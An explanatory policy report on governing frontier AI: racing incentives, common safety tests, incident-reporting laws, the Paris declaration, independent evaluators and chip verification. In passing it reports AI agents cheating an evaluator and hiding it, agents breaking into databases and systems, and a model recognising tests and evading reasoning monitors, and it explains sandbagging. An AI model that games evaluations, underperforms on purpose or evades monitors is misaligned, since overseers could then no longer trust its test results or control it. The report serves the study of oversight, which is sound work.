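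In November METR reviewed another part of the same report, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

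The evidence for the other two dangers is thinner. On misuse, Amodei wrote in an October reply, which Mowshowitz reprinted, that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help people with biological work, and that it had blocked possible attempts to use the models for bioweapons. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, for good reason.

The risk of concentrated power is even harder to test, because no laboratory experiment can measure whether a company or a government would abuse a decisive lead. The case for worrying about it rests on political history and on how large the lead might be. Altman warned the Council of a world "where power is concentrated, decisions are opaque", and Delangue's point about asymmetry raises much the same worry. But concentrated power was not among the three threats that Anthropic analysed in August, which were misalignment, automated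 research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide on the forum LessWrong.

### Why one company's caution is not enough

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that five companies each independently run a 2% chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 9.6%. If one company becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls only to about 7.8%.

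The premise that no company can manage the risk alone is strongest when several companies are close together at the frontier. If one company is far ahead, its models may pose most of the danger, and its caution could remove most of that danger, at least until the others catch up. A leader that slows down still delays the danger for some time, which helps if someone uses that time to reduce the risk.

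A company can also overestimate its own caution. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic believed it had the best record in the industry for preventing these risks. Yet one of its four incidents took place in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August. A first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, even though Anthropic was looking hard through its own records and had good reason to get the answer right. Staff found the incident while gathering material for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

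The usual argument for collective action is the stronger claim that competition stops companies from being cautious even when they want to be. A small example from game theory shows how this could happen.

### A two-player example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down for safety or race. Higher numbers are better, and they cover everything a company cares about, including money, influence and not causing a disaster.

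| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies could end up racing without being reckless or stupid, even if each sincerely preferred that both slow down.

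If some authority imposes a penalty of 2 for racing with probability *p*, the expected penalty is 2*p*. When the rival slows, racing is worth 4 − 2*p* and slowing is worth 3. When the rival races, racing is worth 1 − 2*p* and slowing is worth 0. In both cases, slowing is the better choice if *p* is greater than one half, because the expected penalty then exceeds the one point a company gains from racing before any penalty.

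The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of getting caught. A penalty of 4 would deter cheating at any probability above one quarter, while a penalty of 1 would not deter anyone even if the authority caught every cheat. The prize also matters, because if racing alone were worth 6 instead of 4, a company with a cautious rival would gain 3 points by racing, and a certain penalty of 2 would not stop it. Goldstein quotes Anthropic making much the same point about AI that can improve itself, saying that the incentive to break an agreement quietly is "enormous" because whoever carries on while the others pause "could inherit the lead".

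Rivals can sometimes cooperate without an authority. Suppose the companies play the original game repeatedly, with no penalty, and once one of them cheats, the other races in every later round. Cheating then earns 4 once and 1 in each later round, instead of 3 every time. With these numbers, slowing down earns at least as much on average as long as each round has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to another. But this works only if the companies can see each other cheat and no single round settles the contest. Cheating is hard to detect, and people worry that self-improving AI could give one company a permanent lead.

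### Altman's denial that there is a race

Altman told the Council that he did not believe the companies were "locked in a race" that stopped them from slowing down. He said that beating a competitor was no reason to make a rash decision, and cited OpenAI's earlier slowdowns.

If he is right, the 4 in the table is too high, because a company that is afraid of its own next model may not much want to win alone. If the 4 becomes a 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is still better when the rival races, by 1 to 0, but slowing is now better when the rival slows, by 3 to 2. The best choice then depends on what the company expects its rival to do. If *q* is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so slowing is better when *q* is greater than one half.

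This version needs no penalty, but each company needs good reason to believe that the other is slowing too. Shared measurements and prompt incident reports could provide some of that assurance. Altman's requests to the Council therefore suit this problem better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company could meet every reporting requirement and still keep racing.

Altman's statement therefore weakens the argument for compulsion, though not the argument for sharing information. A chief executive who can slow down alone also can't claim that doing so requires a global agreement. But the statement doesn't undermine the simplest form of the premise, because OpenAI's restraint doesn't bind other companies, and a less careful one may still assign a 4 where Altman assigns a 2.

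Some evidence suggests that he was telling the truth. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that after the summer's accidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic had also held back the release of Mythos Preview in April.

But these slowdowns affected only one kind of training or one release, and both companies continued developing AI. ABC News noted that both released new models in the days between their calls to "pace the frontier" and the Council meeting. By November Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The latest version of its safety policy had dropped earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough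 assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

He has also argued for staying in front. In the October reply, he described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company raises standards for everyone by showing that careful development is possible. He thinks this works far better from the frontier than from behind it. If he is right, a company that slows down alone loses influence over safety as well as sales, which moves the payoffs back towards those in the original table. The employees' statement in July, which OpenAI helped to word, also blamed the competitive pressure that every company and country faces. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark, unless he meant that OpenAI can slow down briefly for a particular danger, not that it can stay slow while others don't.

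Competition also limits what outsiders can learn. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions protect a business advantage, but they may also be sensible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make it harder to slow frontier development. They also leave less information for rivals who need to know whether Anthropic is slowing down.

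### Harm and models that cross borders

The same table applies to two countries, except for the penalty. A government can fine a company in its own territory, but no higher authority can fine the governments of the United States and China. Other states would have to impose any penalty, through trade, sanctions or limits on access to chips.

Harm from AI crosses borders easily. Agents run by OpenAI, an American company, got into an Australian government database, but Australian law did not govern how OpenAI ran its tests. Models also cross borders, especially open-weight ones. GLM 5.2 passed from a Chinese developer to an American chip company and then to Hugging Face's security team during an emergency. A model with dangerous abilities could spread the same way. But Hugging Face, the victim in that emergency, benefited from having GLM 5.2, which is a reason to be careful about safeguards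 that simply try to keep models within national borders.

Closed models are easier to restrict. Goldstein writes that in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The order showed how much one government can do when it has jurisdiction over the developer. The accidents that led France to call the meeting also involved two American companies, which US law could have regulated. While the United States leads in AI, its domestic rules could remove a large part of the danger without other countries' agreement.

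Goldstein doubts that the American lead will last. It rests mainly on American companies' better access to computing power, and he thinks China is determined to close the gap. As the gap closed, American rules would cover a shrinking share of frontier AI development. If those rules slowed only American companies, they could make that share shrink faster, which is the prisoner's dilemma again, this time between countries.

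In June Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. It pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier arms control arrangements took decades to build. Goldstein agrees and adds another obstacle, China, which Anthropic's analysis never names. He expects Beijing to be interested in safeguards mostly as a way to reduce the American advantage. He may be right, but a government can want to hold back a rival and also fear losing control of its own systems, and that fear would be enough for some agreements.

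The premise that no country can manage the risk alone is truer of the future than of the present, like the premise about catastrophe. One country could do a great deal today, but it could do less against a foreign frontier model and very little against an open-weight model already on thousands of computers.

### Whether the safeguards have to be global

Even if no company or country can manage the risk alone, the world may not need a single set of rules, let alone a single regulator. Separate national rules might be enough if governments also shared what they learned. Aviation works roughly this way. Countries agree on safety standards, and each has its own authority to license airlines and ground aircraft. Shang and Tan reported that Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that states should decide on AI controls at the national level, while Barrot urged them to write rules together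 within the UN. The American government also preferred national rules, for its own reasons.

In the two-player example, one company could be in the United States and the other in China. If each government imposes the penalty of 2 on its own company, and catches it more than half the time, both companies slow down without a world authority punishing either. But each government needs confidence that the other is enforcing its law, because otherwise it has a reason to be lenient with its own company. On this reasoning, the part that has to be international is mostly knowledge of what the models can do, what has gone wrong, and whether the other side is keeping its word. Most of what Amodei and Altman asked for falls into these three categories.

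National rules combined with shared good practice could fail in two ways. First, a government might not want to restrain its own companies because it values leading in AI more than it fears an accident, and exchanging good practice would not change its mind. Second, there may not be much good practice to share yet. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report test scores, but it is hard to tell whether a model has become safer or has only learned to do well on the tests. Two countries could therefore follow the same procedures in good faith and both misjudge whether their systems are safe.

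Preventing misuse also requires more countries to take part than preventing loss of control does. Only a handful of countries can build a frontier model, so an agreement among them would cover most of the danger of losing control of one. But a person who wants to make a biological weapon needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, from anywhere. Amodei's proposed ban on such uses is therefore one of the better candidates for a rule that every state adopts, even if most other safeguards begin with a small group of states.

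A stronger international authority could, at least on paper, deter a reluctant government, but if it decided who may train the most capable models, it would also control access to technology that, according to the appeal, could give its owner too much power. The states that dominate the authority might exempt themselves or use safety as a pretext to keep competitors out. Established companies might do the same through the experts they lend it. Bengio's proposal to license frontier AI carries more of this risk than anything the two executives asked for. Delangue's experience is a milder example, in which a central decision about what is safe locked out a legitimate user.

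Leaving things as they are can also concentrate power. In the table, a company or country gets 4 if it races ahead while the other holds back, and part of that payoff is power over everyone else. The risk that an authority would abuse its position should therefore be weighed against the risk that the winner of a race would. Governments could reduce the risk from an authority by limiting the grounds on which it may act, opening its decisions to appeal, and separating the power to inspect from the power to forbid. An authority that could only inspect and report would have little power to abuse, but it would depend on national governments to act on its findings, including governments whose own companies were in the lead.

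## Common safety tests and incident reports

Altman and Amodei asked the Council for common safety tests and incident reports. If each government enforces its own rules and relies on the others mainly for information, it needs both. Evaluators run tests to learn, before anyone gets hurt, what a model could do. Companies and victims file incident reports on what models have already done.

### A biological test, step by step

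Evaluators first have to choose a danger narrow enough to measure. "Biological risk" is too broad, but they might test whether a model could help someone with basic laboratory training and no expertise in disease make a pathogen capable of starting an epidemic. The person's level of expertise matters a lot because a model that adds nothing to an expert's knowledge could still greatly help a student.

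They then set a capability threshold, the measured level of ability at which extra duties begin. Evaluators can't test the harmful outcome itself, so they use safer substitutes. The cheapest is to give the model written questions about laboratory problems and compare its score with experts' scores. A better and much more expensive method is a controlled trial, in which one group attempts harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help and another group has only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is the "uplift" from the model. Governments might agree, for example, that a model crosses the threshold if people who use it succeed twice as often as people who don't. Officials would have to choose that ratio based on how much added risk they will accept, because science can't determine it.

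The third step is to give evaluators access to the model before its release. They need a version without the usual refusals and filters, because otherwise they can't tell whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge or withholds it. Seeing the model's reasoning also helps. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, along with the raw text the models produce as they work through a problem.

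Evaluators then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. A model may do badly only because nobody gave it a search tool, enough time or clear instructions, so evaluators vary the instructions, add tools, allow repeated attempts and sometimes train the model a little further on similar tasks. They usually have weeks to find the tricks that work, while attackers may have months or years after the release, so the result is best understood as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

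Next, the developer puts the safeguards back, and a "red team" of testers tries to get round them. Even if a filter stops 99% of forbidden requests, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent. A developer can reduce that chance by closing accounts after a few suspicious requests, so the red team should test the account checks as well as the filter. This step offers much less reassurance for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

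Finally, someone has to decide what to do about the result. A model below the threshold might go on sale with ordinary monitoring, while one above it might need stronger safeguards, a delay, or a release limited to vetted laboratories. Countries could share the first five steps without a common regulator, since each could leave this last decision to its own authorities.

### Why two countries can test the same model and disagree

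Suppose a model completes a hard planning task in 20% of its attempts, and two countries have both set the threshold for a dangerous model at 50%. The first country allows one attempt per task, reports a score of 20% and clears the model. The second allows ten attempts and counts the task as done if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the model has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so the second country finds it dangerous.

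Neither is mistaken, because they assume different attackers. Ten tries help an attacker who can recognise a correct answer, but one who can't may follow a wrong answer.

Countries can also get different results by chance, especially in trials with people, which are slow and expensive and therefore often small. Suppose 4 of 40 people succeed without the model and 8 of 40 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, which crosses the threshold in the earlier example. But the margin of error on that ten-point difference is about 15 points either way, so a second country could repeat the trial without error and find no effect.

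Two countries may also get different results because one tested an earlier version of the model, or a version with its filters still on. Their questions may differ too, since each country may keep its hardest biology questions secret. Publishing them could reveal dangerous knowledge and would let developers train their models on the answers. When the questions differ, the two governments can't compare their scores directly.

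They could reduce the problem by first running both tests on the same reference model, which would show whether one test is consistently harsher. This would not settle how much risk is acceptable, and a government may be tempted to accept more risk when a company from its own country is waiting to release the model.

### What an incident report has to settle

A test can cover only the dangers its designers have thought of. Incident reports can reveal others, if somebody sees enough of them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern.

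The hardest part of incident reporting is deciding what counts as an incident. A definition limited to deaths or major damage would leave out the Hugging Face break-in, while one that included every chatbot mistake would make the serious cases hard to find. Near misses are worth including because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

People may also agree that an incident was serious but disagree about what kind of failure it was. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel treated a failure of company oversight as a failure of model alignment. They worry that this makes corporate misbehaviour look like a technical mystery and sidelines ordinary legal liability. The panel did acknowledge the company's part. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came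 Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), it said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, though it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

Both explanations can be true, and an initial report does not need to settle between them. On a good form, the company would record what the system did, what it had access to and which safeguards failed. Investigators could debate the cause later. The company also would not have to classify its own accident when one answer might expose it to legal liability.

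A workable system would accept incident reports from developers, victims and employees. The developer is the obvious source because it holds the logs, but a victim may notice the damage first without knowing that an AI caused it, and an employee may know about an incident that managers would rather not report. Reports would probably go first to a national authority, which could then warn other governments. According to Xinhua, Altman wanted the secure channels to also include critical infrastructure operators and technical experts, since they may have to repair the weakness.

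Faster incident reports tend to be less accurate, so the usual approach is a short alert within hours or days, followed by a full account once the company understands what happened. Some of that account has to stay secret, at least for a time, including unfixed weaknesses, personal data and biological details. The authority could still publish the kind of incident, its consequences and the lesson for other developers.

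### Deadlines in aviation, the EU and California

Aviation has the most mature system. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, sets out how countries notify each other of accidents and investigate them. Investigations aim only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. For less serious events, EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others to report hazards, and limits their employers' ability to punish them for honest mistakes.

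Two laws already impose similar duties on AI companies. The EU AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 | Aircraft accident or serious incident | Country where it happened, to the other countries concerned | Minimum delay, then a preliminary report within 30 days |
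| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Event that poses a significant risk to aviation safety | Staff to their employer, then employer to the authority | 72 hours for each step |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider to the national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
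| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Developer to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |

SB 53 also gives a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice for frontier models sets specific reporting deadlines, which Article 55 leaves vague. The code allows between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

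The accidents of summer 2026 expose gaps in both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents seem to fit, since the UN panel found that they had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. But deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it, so OpenAI could argue that the incident doesn't qualify. The AI Act's duties mainly concern models that a company has placed on the market, and the summer's accidents involved unreleased ones.

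Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, so a 15-day reporting deadline that began at discovery would have started about seven months after the incident. A company that never searches its logs might never have anything to report. A reporting rule therefore also needs to make companies monitor for incidents and set a minimum standard for doing so.

Aviation notices also have the advantage of crossing borders. Under Annex 13, the country that designed an aircraft must be told about a crash even if it happens on the other side of the world. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires the authorities to warn, say, Australia that an American company's agent has entered an Australian database. This is the clearest gap that a common international mechanism could fill.

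The comparison has limits because an AI accident may leave traces only in the developer's own records, which would make it easier to hide than an aircraft crash. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, said in its press release that "we are not starting from zero", but that the practices of aviation, medicine and cybersecurity may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor.

### Bengio's proposals to the Council

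Bengio wanted companies to have much less control over what outsiders know. In his speech on 23 September, also published in Policy Magazine, he asked for "true scientific independence from the companies", including a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* would require developers to monitor and report all security incidents, a far broader requirement than California's four categories. He also wanted licensing and compulsory liability insurance.

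Bengio's most demanding proposal was that developers show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". This would reverse the burden of proof. In the biological test, evaluators look for evidence of danger, and the developer can usually go ahead if they find none. Under Bengio's rule, the developer would need positive evidence of safety, as a drug company does before it can sell a medicine.

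Including training in the rule closes the gap Delangue had pointed out in safeguards that begin at release. But a developer would then have to make its case before the model exists, using evidence from smaller models, its training plan, and the strength of the computer systems meant to contain the new model. METR's reviewers did not think Anthropic's report was enough to confidently rule out misalignment even in existing models. If regulators applied the standard strictly, they might have to stop all frontier training until the science improved.

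Bengio might think that is the right result. Altman came close to agreeing with him. According to Xinhua, he told the Council that a company should build a system only if it has strong evidence that it can align the system, monitor it and keep it safe. They differ most over who should judge the evidence. Bengio wanted independent experts to do it, backed by a licence, while Altman, in Xinhua's summary, did not mention anyone who could overrule the company.

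Insurance could give developers some incentive to be careful, even if regulators don't foresee every danger, because insurers would charge careless developers more. It works less well for the largest risks. Many countries cap the liability of nuclear operators, partly because private insurers can't cover the worst possible accident, and an AI catastrophe could be worse.

### The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026

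Seven weeks after the Council meeting, French President Emmanuel Macron got some governments and companies to sign a common text. The Élysée's version is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories. The companies it lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

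The lists of signatories differ because the declaration stayed open for new signatures. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society groups. One of these groups is LawZero, Bengio's safety organisation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the discussions.

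The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover loss of control and misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing methods and stress-test results. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, a promise that has force only where such standards have been adopted.

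The developers themselves committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to building ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment directly addresses the problem of unreleased models. They will also support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could keep this commitment without giving anyone new access.

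The commitments on incidents are weaker. All the signatories committed in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. On the details, they only "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no definition, deadline or recipient for a report. Governments made one firmer promise, to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

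None of this is legally binding. The Dutch government classifies the declaration as a diplomatic statement, and the text contains no penalty or procedure for signatories that break their commitments. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair. Journalists, employees and other governments can still hold the companies to a public promise, but whether that changes anything depends on whether the framework and the repository are ever created.

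### Models that recognise a test

Common safety tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves roughly the same in testing as it would elsewhere, and that assumption is getting weaker. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which sets out the company's safety findings for the model, reported more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

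A model that recognised the biological test might hide what it knows, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear to fall below the threshold. Or it might refuse every dangerous request from the red team but be less careful with ordinary customers. Signs that a model recognises a test do not prove that it is doing either, but they make a good result harder to trust.

If a model can tell that it is being tested, running more tests does not show how it behaves the rest of the time. A model that misbehaved in 1% of its runs would produce 300 clean runs in a row only about 5% of the time, so a clean record of that length would normally be good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. But if the model recognises the tests, those runs show only how often it misbehaves during tests.

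A model can also be more dangerous when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation before Claude broke into real systems, so Claude had a reason to treat its targets as imaginary. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model will behave well because it suspects a test.

Testers have some partial remedies. They can build tests from records of real work, which give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. They can also train the model further on the task, which makes it harder for the model to conceal an ability because the training rewards success. Another option is to compare test results with logs of what the model does for real users. Incident reports are especially useful here because they describe what models did outside the planned tests, including things nobody had thought to test for.

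Two countries need to use the same protocol to compare results, but a protocol published in the planned public repository may end up in the training data of the next generation of models, which could then recognise it. Governments could publish the method but keep the questions secret and replace them often. Outsiders would then have to trust the evaluators about questions they couldn't see.

### Evaluators who depend on the companies

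Evaluators depend on the access companies give them, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both offered more. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees. The six evaluators have company equipment, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

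OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic gave one organisation very broad access, while its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI divided the work among four groups, which makes it less dependent on one team's judgment, but a limited scope may keep any one group from seeing how the findings relate. METR works with both companies, so it may be able to compare them. Because METR is prominent, a mistake in its methods could also affect what the public believes about two of the leading laboratories at once.

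METR's November assessment showed how such terms work in practice. Anthropic heavily redacted the assessment, but METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR also had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the pilot earlier in the year, by contrast, METR reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

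The comparison suggests a trade-off in which evaluators who see more also learn more information that a company has good reason to protect, so the public can check less of the reasoning behind their conclusions. METR's assurance that it saw the evidence and was satisfied may not be enough for a foreign government deciding whether to trust a test. The comparison does not show that Anthropic became more secretive, because the subjects were different.

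*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out what the company expects of evaluators, including expertise and independence. For example, they should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Hugging Face knows more than most organizations about what an escaped agent can do, but its independence is open to question because it now belongs to Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

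A second team can repeat a test only if it also gets access, and companies currently decide who gets it. Governments could change that by making access a legal condition of developing or selling frontier models, as Amodei had proposed in September. Officials with security clearance could then read the evidence that METR had to leave out. They could share their conclusions with other governments, though rival governments might not believe them.

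## Checking that companies and countries keep their promises

Verification means checking that another party is keeping a commitment without having to trust its word. Testing shows what a model can do once its developer has handed it over, but verifiers also have to find undisclosed models, chips and training runs.

Someone who tests only the models a company sells can underestimate what it has, even when the company has broken no promise. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic published figures on 4 December 2026 for three models it had never released. The strongest of the three scored 186.3 on an index that combines many benchmarks, while Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

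Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break verification of AI rules into four tasks:

- confirm that declared models and their outputs were produced in the way the developer claims
- confirm that those models have the properties the rules require
- account for all the computing done in known data centres
- make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre large enough to break the rules

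Capability tests help only with the second task. A party that wanted to cheat would do so wherever it was least likely to be caught, so a system that catches 90% of violations in three of the tasks and 20% in the fourth would catch only about 20% of deliberate cheating. Better capability tests wouldn't raise that figure if the weakest task were finding undeclared data centres.

Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. This includes training a frontier model or serving one to millions of people, but not what a person or small team does with a finished model.

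### Counting chips and computing

Most proposals start with chips because few companies can make the advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore register every new AI chip and track it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically feasible today, but they leave aside the legal and commercial obstacles and whether states would allow it.

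Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even a complete register of owners would not show what the chips are being used for.

Satellites can help find large data centres by their unusual cooling equipment. In the one open analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, detection was reliable for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but much less reliable for smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but they don't publish their results.

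Once a verifier knows where the chips are, it can estimate how much work they have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for auditing the customers of cloud companies:

computing used = peak speed of a chip × share of that speed actually used × seconds of use × number of chips

A customer who rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of peak speed for 90 days uses about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in total. Under the proposal, cloud companies would report such totals twice a year to the US export control agency or to accredited auditors, with billing records as evidence.

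An audit like this can show that a customer used too little computing to train a model above some limit, but not what the customer used the computing for. The same 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations could go into training one large model, running hundreds of small experiments or running a popular chatbot. The audit also covers only companies that keep and submit the records.

### Inspections, monitoring and whistleblowers

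Inspectors could visit data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as the simplest method and the one with the strongest precedent, because the IAEA has long combined site visits with accounting for nuclear material. An inspector can count the chips in a building and compare the total with the number declared. But inspections take a lot of staff and show the state of a site only on the day of the visit. An inspector also can't tell what chips are computing by looking at them.

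Monitoring training runs is meant to supply that information. Some proposals would use security features inside the chips to log their activity, and others would attach separate devices to record the data passing between chips or the power they draw. A verifier could then rerun part of a declared training run and check whether it gives the same result.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world. A device would compute short codes, called hashes, from all the traffic and record the time of each. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes. The hashes don't reveal the data, which matters because no company or government will accept a check that gives its rival a copy of its best model. The method can expose a false account of what a known data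 centre did, but it doesn't detect undeclared data centres.

Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified. But many of the devices do not exist yet, and no determined government has tried to defeat those that do. The authors expect that states could get around both the chip-based methods and the external devices until engineers make substantial progress.

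Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and a whistleblower may be able to report what a project is for, which a power meter can't measure. Scher and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a data centre depends on many people, including researchers, operators, equipment suppliers and cooling technicians. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, a secret shared by ten people would come out about 18% of the time, and one shared by 200 people about 98% of the time.

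Those chances are not independent, because people who work for the same government may all stay silent for fear of the same punishment. A programme would have to offer them a safe way to reach someone outside the country, and perhaps protection for their families. Baker and colleagues think such programmes are close to ready for use but are unsure how well they would work, for much the same reason. The governments that signed the Paris declaration promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, but neither the United States nor China signed it. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a country is complying, though inspectors can use a detailed report to decide where to go.

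### A ban on using AI to make biological weapons

Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) reports on Amodei's proposed ban. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons themselves. In a message to its members on 7 December 2026, Guterres reminded them that the convention gives governments no way to verify that others comply and has no permanent body to assess scientific developments, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

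The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Governments spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the system would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Verification is difficult because much of the equipment and knowledge used to make vaccines can also be used to make weapons.

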